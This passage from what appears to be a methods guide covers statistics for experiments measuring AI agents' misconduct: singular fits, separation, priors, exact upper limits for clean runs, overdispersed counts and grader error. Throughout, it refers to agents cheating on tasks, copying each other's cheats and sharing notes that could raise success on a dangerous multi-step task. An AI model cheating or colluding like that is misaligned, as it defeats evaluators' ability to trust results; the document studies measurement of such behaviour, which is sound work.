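The fitted average for model B is higher than the observed rate because the mixed-effects model uses the same σ for both AI models. The fitted average therefore allows for an occasional very bad run, although none occurred in the eight runs.

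Both rates are valid. The typical rate describes how much misconduct an operator will see in a run that is neither unusually good nor unusually bad, and the average rate describes how much to expect over many runs, which is usually what matters for safety. Software prints coefficients for the typical run, so converting them directly into percentages can make misconduct look much rarer than it is on average. Reports must say which rate they give, and we recommend giving the average for misconduct.

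### A run variance estimated at zero

The most common failure is a *singular fit*, in which the software estimates σ at exactly zero. All random effects are then zero, and the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression that treats agents as independent. Its standard errors are the same as those from pseudoreplication, even though the analysis is still called a mixed model.

The estimated variance between runs is often zero even when runs do differ. With few runs, the run averages may by chance vary no more than they would if all agents were independent, and the best-fitting variance is then zero. For normally distributed outcomes and eight runs of five agents, the estimate is zero in 28% of experiments when the true intraclass correlation is 0.1, and in 55% when runs don't differ at all. Simulations in *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability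 Analysis* (2026), a study of how products age, gave similar results. When the fitted model included a random effect that was absent from the simulated data, the estimated variance of that effect was zero in 52% to 57% of data sets. An estimate of zero is therefore only weak evidence that runs don't differ.

In the example, a fit to model B's data alone is singular, because a single cheating agent can't show clustering. The joint fit avoids this only because its estimate of σ comes from model A's data.

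When a fit is singular, the safest response is to return to the run averages, whose standard error does not require an estimate of σ. The experimenter should not remove the run effect and continue, because the experiment's design lets agents in a run affect each other, whatever the estimate.

### When one model has no misconduct

If model B's one cheating agent had been honest, the best estimate of β would be infinite, because every increase in β would bring model B's fitted rate closer to zero and so fit the data better. Statisticians call this *separation*. It can happen even when a model sometimes cheats. With a typical log-odds of −4 and a σ of 3, the average rate is 12.6%, but eight runs of five agents contain no cheating 7% of the time. If agents were independent with the same average rate, this would happen in only 0.5% of experiments.

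When an estimate is infinite, software often stops at some large number without reporting the problem. *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2022) gives an example from ecology, with 80 observations in ten blocks, on whether sea stars attack corals that harbour crabs, shrimp, both or neither. When one atypical observation is removed, the estimated effects are infinite. One optimisation routine nevertheless gave −17.7 for the effect of having both crabs and shrimp, with a standard error of 10.7, and another gave −17.2. A standard error this large can make a strong effect look insignificant.

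*Firth estimation* adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. In a plain logistic regression comparing two models, this is equivalent to adding half a cheating agent and half an honest one to each model's counts. With 12 of 40 against 0 of 40, the rates become 12.5 of 41 and 0.5 of 41, and the odds ratio is about 36. The regression still doesn't account for dependence between agents in the same run, because it has no run effect.

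Sterzinger and Kosmidis extend the idea to mixed models. They combine a Firth-type penalty on the fixed effects with a second penalty that keeps the random-effect variance away from both zero and infinity. Both penalties weaken as the data grow. They compare their method with a popular software package that uses default prior distributions instead. With the package's normal priors, the estimated difference between corals with both protectors and corals with neither was 4.7 or 5.8 on the log-odds scale, depending on which group was the baseline. The new method gave 9.6 with either baseline. In 10,000 simulated data sets with the same layout, the default priors pulled effects too strongly towards zero, so the 95% intervals missed the true value too often. Ordinary maximum likelihood had problems in 9% of the data sets.

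When one AI model has no events, the penalty makes the estimated odds ratio finite but also determines much of its value. An odds ratio of 36 should therefore be reported with its interval and the name of the method.

### Approximations to the likelihood

The likelihood of a logistic mixed model is an integral that averages over all values of the random effects, and it has no exact formula. *Adaptive quadrature* approximates the integral with a weighted sum over selected points and can be very accurate when there is one random effect. The *Laplace approximation* uses a single point and is common when there are several random effects. *Quasi-likelihood* methods, which include pseudo-likelihood, repeatedly replace the yes-or-no data with approximately normal data and fit a linear mixed model to the result.

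Standard errors can be too small even when the integral is accurate. In simulations by Thompson and colleagues, adaptive quadrature gave standard errors that were 12% too small with eight clusters of about 1,000 people. A restricted form of pseudo-likelihood, which corrects for estimating the variance from few clusters, did better. The researchers recommend it for trials with up to 30 clusters, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus the number of cluster-level coefficients. The example would have 16 − 2 = 14 degrees of freedom.

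This recommendation probably doesn't carry over to misconduct that spreads within a run. The highest intraclass correlation in those simulations was 0.1 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.84 in the example. Sterzinger and Kosmidis warn that quasi-likelihood can be badly biased when the random effects vary widely. The random effects vary that widely when cheating occurs in blocks of five, four and three.

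With eight clusters of about ten people, the recommended method found a false effect in only 0.8% of simulations instead of the intended 5%, so it would also miss many real effects. When the outcome was also rare, up to 10% of the models produced no usable fit. Experiments with AI agents normally combine few clusters, small clusters and a rare outcome, though Thompson and colleagues consider that combination unlikely in practice.

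Researchers often skip the small-sample corrections that exist. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 100 trials, of which 37% had fewer than 20 clusters. Forty-six trials used mixed models and 21 used generalised estimating equations, a method described below. None of the trials using either method reported a small-sample correction.

### Dependence that a random intercept misses

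A shared random effect can make agents in a run more alike but not less alike. When agents compete for a single answer key and exactly one cheats in every run, the model estimates σ at zero and treats the agents as independent, so its standard error is too large. This error is cautious, but it could hide a real difference between two AI models. Run averages handle this case without adjustment.

Omitting a *random slope* is more dangerous. A random intercept for the scenario allows some scenarios to produce more cheating than others, but it holds the difference between the models constant across scenarios. If that difference does vary, the analysis treats the variation as ordinary noise between runs and underestimates the uncertainty.

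In the four-scenario version of the example, the AI models differ by 80, 30, 0 and 0 points. A linear mixed model of the run averages with only a random intercept for scenario gives the average difference a standard error of 12.1 points and p = 0.045. Adding a random slope, which lets the difference vary between scenarios, raises the standard error to 18.9 points and the p-value to 0.24. An experimenter who leaves out the random slope would report a significant difference between the AI models that comes mostly from one scenario.

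Adding the slope makes a singular fit more likely, because each additional variance can be estimated as zero. *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (2024) examines trials in which an effect may differ between subgroups of patients. A model with separate random effects for each subgroup led to more singular fits than one with a common random intercept. The study evaluates a two-step procedure that returns to the simpler model whenever the fit is singular. We would not rely on this procedure with few scenarios, since a singular fit is weak evidence that the effect is constant. A t-test on one difference per scenario keeps the variation in the effect across scenarios in the standard error.

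### The beta-binomial model and estimating equations

Two alternatives estimate the average rate directly. The *beta-binomial model* draws each run's cheating rate from a beta distribution, which can concentrate near 0 and 1. It has two parameters, the average rate and the intraclass correlation. With an average of 30% and a correlation of 0.73, as for model A, it predicts no cheating in 58% of runs and cheating by all five agents in 19%. If the agents were independent with the same average, these figures would be 17% and 0.2%. Model A had no cheating in five of eight runs, and all five agents cheated in one.

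The model suits all-or-nothing misconduct well and is a natural basis for bounds on rare events. Like the random intercept, its standard form can't represent a negative correlation, and it has no simple way to include differences between agents in the same run.

*Generalised estimating equations* (GEE) model the average probability of cheating with a regression that has no random effects. The experimenter guesses how agents in the same run are correlated, and the method uses that guess to weight them. The standard errors are clustered by run, so they don't rely on the guess being right. GEE can handle negative correlation between agents and can include characteristics of individual agents as predictors.

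This protection needs many clusters. Thompson and colleagues say uncorrected standard errors need about 40 to 50, and they tested two corrections for smaller samples. The better one, by Fay and Graubard, enlarges each cluster's contribution to the variance, much as CR2 and CR3 do. With this correction, false positives were too frequent in 6% of their scenarios, compared with 1% for unweighted cluster summaries. At the highest correlation they tested, GEE also had on average 10% less power than the cluster summaries. GEE is therefore useful when the question is about individual agents and there are at least a dozen or so runs, but it doesn't improve a simple comparison of two models.

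Thompson summarised each cluster by its log-odds, after adding half an event and half a non-event to every cluster so that the log-odds were defined for clusters without events. With small clusters and a rare outcome, this adjustment biased the estimated effects towards zero. Averaging the percentages, as in the example, avoids the bias.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior distribution*, which gives the plausibility of each value of α, β and σ before the data are seen. It combines the prior with the likelihood to produce a *posterior distribution*. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability.

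A Bayesian analysis helps in small experiments because it averages over all plausible values of σ and never treats σ as exactly zero. A weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values but little else, keeps β finite when one model has no misconduct. The software is also more likely to converge on an answer. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) cites simulations in which Bayesian logistic models converged up to 82 times as often as conventional ones. But convergence only means that the computation worked, and the answer can still depend heavily on the prior.

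*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-known Bayesian framework for AI evaluation. It fits hierarchical models in which, for example, questions belong to subject areas and each area's score comes from a common distribution. This pulls the estimates for areas with little data towards the overall average. The paper demonstrates the framework in three analyses of two data sets.

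In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). A simple average over all questions would lie close to the reasoning score, because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put the overall score midway between the two. Another example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model found differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary t-tests, and also showed that one difference was larger than the other.

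The remaining analysis, of the second data set, is closest to an experiment on agents. Four AI models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, usually ten times per task and setting. On most tasks, a model either succeeded in every attempt or failed in every attempt. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial model did, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations of agents. The finding supports using it for misconduct that affects whole runs. They also conclude that more reasoning effort improved performance. Their comparison of statistical models is weak evidence for this, because the one without reasoning effort was binomial and so differed from the best-fitting, beta-binomial model in two respects. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are more convincing, as they were clearly positive for o3-mini at every level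 of difficulty and for o1 on all but the hard tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues say that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their three demonstrations don't test this, since even the GAIA data contain 11,650 attempts. They also propose treating two models as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule fails badly in small experiments. In the example, the 95% intervals from the run averages are −6% to 66% for model A and −3% to 8% for model B. These are confidence intervals, but applying the same rule to them would treat a model with 30% cheating as equivalent to one with 2.5%, because the first estimate is so uncertain.

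### How much the prior on the run variance matters

With eight runs per model, the choice of prior on σ noticeably affects the estimates, whereas with hundreds of runs any reasonable prior would have little effect. The table shows the most probable values for the example under four priors on σ, with flat priors on α and β. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and its scale is the standard deviation of the full distribution.

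| Prior on σ | Most probable σ | Odds ratio, A against B | Average rate, model A | Average rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0 | 17 | 30% | 2.5% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.8 | about 30 | 26% | 2.6% |
| Half-normal, scale 2.5 | 3.0 | about 60 | 26% | 3.5% |
| Flat | 4.2 | about 150 | 27% | 4.3% |

The average rates hardly change, but the odds ratio for a typical run changes almost tenfold. This is another reason to report averages.

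The tightest prior does the most harm, although the harm isn't visible in the estimated rates. These data are about 11,000 times as likely if σ is 4.2 as if it is zero, but a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 makes 4.2 so improbable that the prior outweighs the data. The analysis then treats the agents as nearly independent, and its credible intervals are far too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues use this scale for several of their standard deviations. It does little harm with thousands of answers, but an experimenter who used it with eight runs would reintroduce pseudoreplication through the prior.

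Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because they state assumptions openly, so other researchers can criticise them. They recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to see whether it implies reasonable results. This check would expose the problem with a prior scale of 0.1 for σ, because the simulated runs would hardly differ and cheating would almost never come in blocks.

Even if a prior passes this check, we recommend trying at least three scales for σ, such as 1, 2.5 and 5, and drawing only conclusions that hold under all of them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) similarly varied the structure of their model in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work, 4 of 77 participants with a chatbot completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without one. A hierarchical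 Bayesian model fitted afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a chatbot multiplies the success rate on a typical new task by 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for the individual tasks. Only the pooled result is therefore robust to the choice of model, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

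AI evaluation researchers disagree about whether these advantages justify the extra choices. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chooses conventional statistics but acknowledges that an interval it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. For the simple comparison in the example, the permutation test on runs is easier to defend and needs no prior. A Bayesian model is worthwhile when the question involves individual agents, or when earlier experiments provide real information about how much runs vary.

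### Checking the method by simulation

Because the failures depend on the layout of the experiment, general advice about the minimum number of runs is less useful than a simulation of the planned analysis:

1. Choose a plausible process in which the two models do not differ, for example a typical log-odds of −4 and a σ of 3 for both.
2. Generate 2,000 experiments with the planned numbers of runs and agents.
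3. Analyse each one exactly as planned, including what happens after a singular fit or a failure to converge.
4. Count the false positives, the singular fits and the infinite estimates, and check how often the 95% interval for the average rate contains the true 12.6%.

With 2,000 experiments, a true false-positive rate of 5% will be estimated at between about 4% and 6%. Failed fits belong in the count. They occur mostly when misconduct is rare or one model has none, so leaving them out makes the method look better than it is.

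The experimenter should then repeat the simulation with a process that violates the model's assumptions. For example, each run could have a 12.6% chance of an outbreak in which all five agents cheat, with no cheating otherwise. The average rate is the same, but the run effects are far from normally distributed. Thompson and colleagues found that moderately skewed or flat distributions of cluster effects made no difference to their results, but this all-or-nothing process is far more extreme than anything they simulated. If the planned mixed model gives too many false positives in either simulation, the run-level test should provide the main result.

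## How certain can one be about misconduct that is rare or never seen?

If model B's one cheating agent had been honest, all eight of its runs would have been clean. The standard error would then be zero because there would be no events to learn from, which is also why a regression's odds ratio becomes infinite. Eight clean runs would not rule out misconduct, so it is useful to estimate how high its rate could still be.

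*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models on 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures, so its bootstrap interval had no width. The paper instead gives an exact upper limit of 8.8% on the model's failure rate.

### Why two standard errors fail near zero

The textbook interval for a proportion, called the *Wald interval*, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If x of n independent observations are events and p̂ = x/n, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With no events, the standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. With one event in eight runs, the interval goes from −10% to 35%.

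Both problems come from calculating the standard error at the observed share. If the true share is 20%, there is a 17% chance that none of eight runs will contain cheating, and the formula will then give a standard error of zero although the real one is large. The interval is also symmetric, although the true share can be much further above an observed share near zero than below it. The t interval on model A's run averages, from −6% to 66%, is symmetric too and extends below zero.

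### Three better intervals

The following intervals assume independent observations. In the example they therefore apply to runs, and to the share of runs with any cheating.

The *Wilson interval* contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated at that rate instead of at the observed share. For no events in eight runs, the upper limit is 32%, because 1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 8) is also 0.32. In general, with z = 1.96, the limits are

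(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer events would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more events would have that probability. Whatever the true rate is, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time.

The *Jeffreys interval* is a Bayesian interval that starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. After x events in n trials, the distribution is beta with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. When there are no events, the lower limit is set to zero by convention.

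| Share of runs with any cheating, 95% interval | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 (model B) | 3 of 8 (model A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −10% to 35% | 4% to 71% |
| Wilson | 0% to 32% | 2% to 47% | 14% to 69% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 37% | 0.3% to 53% | 9% to 76% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 26% | 1% to 45% | 12% to 71% |

*Coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true rate. With eight runs there are only nine possible results, so anyone can calculate it exactly:

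| True share of runs with cheating | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| 10% | 56% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| 30% | 93% | 94% | 99% | 93% |

The Wald interval is least reliable when misconduct is rare, because most experiments then observe no misconduct. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of high success rates, which are statistically equivalent to low misconduct rates. With ten observations and a true success rate of 95%, the Wald interval contained the true rate 40% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage never fell below 89% in those simulations, but the table shows that it can be lower at more extreme rates.

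We recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for claims that misconduct is rare. It is wider than necessary on average, but in a safety claim, an upper limit that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the Wald interval in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all.

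The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the intended coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. That preference makes sense for accuracy scores, but their results are averages over all rates from 0 to 1, few of which are as low as the rate of rare misconduct.

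A further simulation by Bowyer and colleagues is closer to experiments on groups of agents. Questions were grouped into tasks, and the success rate varied from task to task according to a beta distribution. With little data, a Bayesian beta-binomial model gave correct coverage, but the other methods they compared, including the ordinary and clustered standard errors, did not. This test favoured the model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that it assumed. When they tried data from other distributions, the model still came close to its intended coverage, while the other methods tended to fall short.

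### No cheating in eight runs of five agents

Suppose none of model B's 40 agents had cheated. The lower limit is then zero however the 5% error is split, so all of the error can go to the upper limit. This *one-sided* 95% upper limit is the misconduct rate at which there would be a 5% chance that none of the 40 agents cheat.

**If the agents are independent** and each misbehaves with probability p, all 40 are honest with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%. For n independent observations with no events, the limit is close to −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 40 agents the rule gives 7.5%.

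If all agents in a run always act alike, a run is effectively one agent. The probability of seeing no misconduct in eight runs is then (1 − p)⁸, where p is the probability of misconduct in a run, and the 95% upper confidence limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31.2%. The rule of three, an approximation that is less accurate for small n, gives 37.5%.

**If the agents are partly alike**, the answer needs a model of how they depend on each other. In the beta-binomial model, the beta distribution of the runs' cheating rates has the parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the average rate, r the intraclass correlation and s = (1 − r)/r. The probability that all five agents in a run are honest is

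[s(1 − p) / s] × [(s(1 − p) + 1) / (s + 1)] × … × [(s(1 − p) + 4) / (s + 4)]

Each factor is the probability that one more agent is honest, given that the agents before it were. For r = 0.5, s equals 1 and the product becomes

(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/4)(1 − p/5)

The first agent is honest with probability 1 − p. If it is, the next is honest with the higher probability 1 − p/2, and so on. The limit on p is 15.6%, because at that value the product of these probabilities is 0.688 and eight clean runs have probability 0.688⁸, or 0.05.

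Model B actually had one cheating agent, so the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of seeing at most one is 5%. This raises the limit from 7.2% to 11.3% for independent agents, and from 15.6% to 20% in the beta-binomial model with r = 0.5.

### Why a clean result can't reveal the correlation

When no cheating is observed, the upper limit on the cheating rate depends heavily on the intraclass correlation r, but the data contain no information for estimating r. The intraclass correlation compares the variance between runs with the total variance, and here both are zero. A cheating rate of zero fits the data perfectly whatever r is.

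A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove this problem. The prior in Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model implies a median correlation r of 0.59. After eight runs of five agents with no cheating, the median would rise to about 0.7, only because a high correlation makes such runs more likely at any given cheating rate. The model's one-sided 95% upper limit on the cheating rate would be about 20%, largely because of the prior.

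The value of r has to come from other data, such as pilot runs in which agents did cheat or runs of a similar model. With model A's r of 0.73, the limit for eight clean runs is 21.3%. A value taken from another model is a guess, so it is better to report the limit for several values of r.

Knowing r is not enough to determine the upper limit on the cheating rate, because different patterns of cheating can have the same correlation. Suppose that in 32% of runs each agent cheats with probability 59%, and that nobody cheats in the other runs. This also gives r = 0.5, but the average cheating rate is 19%. There would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cheating in eight runs, so the beta-binomial limit of 15.6% would be too low.

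The limit of 31% holds however agents in a run influence each other. The share of agents who cheat can't exceed the share of runs with any cheating, because the two are equal even when every agent in those runs cheats. Eight independent clean runs limit the share of affected runs to 31%, and therefore the share of agents who cheat as well. We recommend reporting this limit first, then any smaller limit with the assumption it depends on.

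### Effective sample size in an exact interval

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against dividing the number of agents by the design effect and putting the result, the effective sample size, into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The formula requires a whole number of independent observations, while the effective sample size comes from a variance and is usually not a whole number. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the actual counts together with one from a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations.

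With no events in eight runs of five, the shortcut gives limits that are too high compared with the beta-binomial model:

| r | Beta-binomial limit | Limit from effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| 0.73 | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| 1 | 31.2% | 31.2% |

At r = 0.5, the 40 agents have an effective sample size of 13.3, but they are as likely to include at least one cheat as about 17.7 independent agents. The figures differ because the effective sample size is based on the design effect, which describes how precisely the agents measure an average rather than how likely they are to include a cheat.

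Anglin's simulations support a version of the shortcut when there are events. They used 5 to 50 people with about 3 or 30 texts each, a success rate of 90% and a within-person correlation of about 0.1. When the clustering was ignored, the Agresti–Coull interval, a close relative of the Wilson interval, contained the true rate only about 65% of the time with 30 texts per person. Coverage was about right after dividing the sample size by the design effect and multiplying the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one.

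For model A, dividing 40 agents by the design effect of 3.9 gives 10.2, and multiplying by (1.96/2.36)² gives 7.0. The Wilson interval for a share of 30% with seven observations runs from 9% to 65%. This interval is a sensible replacement for the t interval of −6% to 66%, although a correlation of 0.73 is far outside the range Anglin tested. The method can't be used for a clean result, because it needs an estimate of r.

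### What a clean result can prove

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change our minds about whether a model is acceptably safe. Let p₁ be an unacceptable rate of harm and p₀ an acceptable one. The probability of n clean tests is (1 − p₁)ⁿ in one case and (1 − p₀)ⁿ in the other. Their ratio is the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. To bring this factor down to τ, an evaluation needs

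n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

independent tests. For telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, halving the odds takes 138 tests, dividing them by ten takes 458 and dividing them by a hundred takes 915. For rates ten times lower, all three numbers are about ten times higher.

The choice of τ depends on the stakes. Kaur shows that τ should be 0.01 if releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the model initially seems as likely to be safe as unsafe.

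One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the one-sided upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. This clean result is good evidence against a rate of 1%, at which only 0.5% of such evaluations would be clean, but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%, at which 59% would be clean. Kaur does not dismiss clean results. For distinguishing 1% from 0.5%, 520 clean answers are stronger evidence than a single harmful one, but below a rate of about 0.13%, the single harmful answer is stronger.

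The number n counts independent tests. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the result of the last, has run one test in Kaur's sense. In experiments on groups of agents, n is therefore the number of runs. Eight clean runs are only 2.6 times as likely if misconduct affects 10% of runs as if it affects 20%.

A clean result can be strengthened by a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones, as well as by more runs. Kaur's formula also applies to any test that reveals misconduct at different rates in the two kinds of model. If a scenario leads to cheating in 90% of runs with an unsafe model and 10% with a safe one, a single clean run divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5. Measuring the higher rate requires a *positive control*, a model known to misbehave. Without one, nobody can tell whether a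 run was clean because the model is safe or because the scenario doesn't lead any model to cheat.

### Counts of acts

When an agent can break a rule repeatedly, the data are counts rather than yes-or-no outcomes. The simplest model for counts is the *Poisson distribution*, which describes acts that occur independently at a constant rate and has a variance equal to its mean. Counts of misconduct usually vary more than this (*overdispersion*), because an agent that has found a working cheat tends to use it again and others may copy it.

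Suppose each of model A's cheating agents had cheated exactly once. The number of acts per run would have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 4.6, about three times the variance of a Poisson distribution with that mean. If each had cheated ten times, the mean would be 15 and the variance 457. The standard error of the mean would then be 1.4 acts under a Poisson model, but 7.6 when calculated from the eight run totals. Treating logged violations as independent therefore becomes more misleading as repeated acts by the same agents lengthen the log.

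The *negative binomial distribution* allows for overdispersion. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the mean and a small k means that acts are concentrated in a few runs. For eight runs without any acts, the upper limit on the mean is 0.37 acts per run under a Poisson distribution, 0.56 if k is 0.5, and 4.1 if k is 0.1. Like the correlation, k can't be estimated from runs without any acts.

Without such a model, a clean result sets no upper limit on the average number of acts. Cheating might occur in only one run in a hundred, and that run might contain ten thousand violations. The 31% limit on the share of affected runs still holds and is usually the better number to report.

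### Time at risk and runs that end early

Counts of misconduct also need a denominator, such as agent-days or agent-rounds, especially when agents can drop out. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), groups of three agents played games in which agents could be eliminated. With Gemini 3 Pro, an average of 1.56 agents survived under one set of rules and 2.72 under another. A comparison of total misconduct per game would partly reflect how many agents remained to commit it.

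To estimate a rate, divide the total number of acts by the total time at risk. The standard error should still come from runs. If run i has yᵢ acts in time tᵢ, the overall rate is R and there are n runs, it is

√[n/(n − 1) × Σ(yᵢ − Rtᵢ)²] / Σtᵢ

Suppose again that each of model A's cheating agents cheated once, and that its first run stopped halfway. The time at risk falls from 40 to 37.5 full agent sessions, so the rate rises from 0.30 to 0.32 acts per session, with a standard error of 0.18.

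This adjustment works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to misconduct. If the environment removes agents that are caught cheating, the agents left at the end are the more honest ones, so their later behaviour is weak evidence about the whole group. If agents cheat because they are about to be eliminated, agents with shorter runs will have higher rates of misconduct. It is safer to compare agents over a period that nearly all of them complete, such as the first ten rounds, and to report dropouts separately.

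A rate per agent-day also treats ten agents observed for three days the same as three agents observed for ten days. That is wrong if agents need time to discover how to cheat. Short runs without misconduct can't rule out misconduct that starts later.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of a clean result depends strongly on what happens later. The paper considers a dangerous task with several steps that an agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at each step and record whether it succeeds. If the agent has a small probability p of success at each of k steps and makes B attempts in total, the probability of completing the task is about Bpᵏ when every failure sends it back to the start, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! when it keeps its progress.

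In their example, the agent failed all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure erases all progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that the probability of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures support that limit for only 10 attempts. The calculation assumes that the agent's chances never rise above those in the tests, whatever happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests can't verify this assumption. Agents that share notes about failed attempts could easily violate it.

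### When most flags are false

All these limits assume that every act is classified correctly. When misconduct is rare, even a grader with a small error rate can produce more false positives than there are real cases.

Suppose that 0.5% of agents cheat, and that a grader flags all of them but also flags 1% of honest agents. Among 1,000 agents, it flags 5 that cheated and about 10 that were honest. Two thirds of the flags are false, and the apparent cheating rate is 1.5%, three times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives a similar example in which the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, and about half of the flags are false.

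The standard correction, by Rogan and Gladen, uses the grader's *sensitivity* (the share of violations it detects) and *specificity* (the share of honest cases it passes):

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here this is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (1 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.5%. The correction is exact if both error rates are known, but in practice researchers estimate them from a *calibration set* of texts that humans have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

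[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the flagged share of n texts, θ the corrected rate, q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ honest texts, and q₁ the sensitivity measured on m₁ violations. When misconduct is rare, θ is close to zero and the last term in the numerator nearly vanishes. The number of violations in the calibration set (m₁) then has little effect on the uncertainty, and the number of honest texts (m₀) has much more. A low sensitivity still makes the corrected rate less certain, because it shrinks the denominator.

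Suppose the grader flagged 15 of 1,000 texts. In the calibration set, it wrongly flagged 2 of 200 honest texts and detected all 50 violations. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adds a few artificial observations to each count, puts the true violation rate between 0% and 2.1%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 honest texts. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 honest texts. The formula also treats the 1,000 texts as independent. If they come from agents in shared runs, the variance of the share flagged should be estimated from the variation between runs.

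Small calibration sets can make the correction for grader error useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one data set was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. No correction helps when the grader flags nothing, as happened with one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026). The grader in that study recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure. If a grader detects one violation in five, never raises a false alarm and flags none of 40 independent agents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 36%, compared with 7% for a grader that misses nothing.

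The correction can also mislead when researchers compare two models but measure the grader's errors on only one. Suppose both models cheat at a rate of 0.5%, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of honest texts from one model and 2% from the other. Correcting both with the 1% figure gives rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, a threefold difference that doesn't exist. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler measured the grader's performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, correcting both models with the same error rates produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign.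 Fiedler therefore advises measuring the grader's errors separately for each model.

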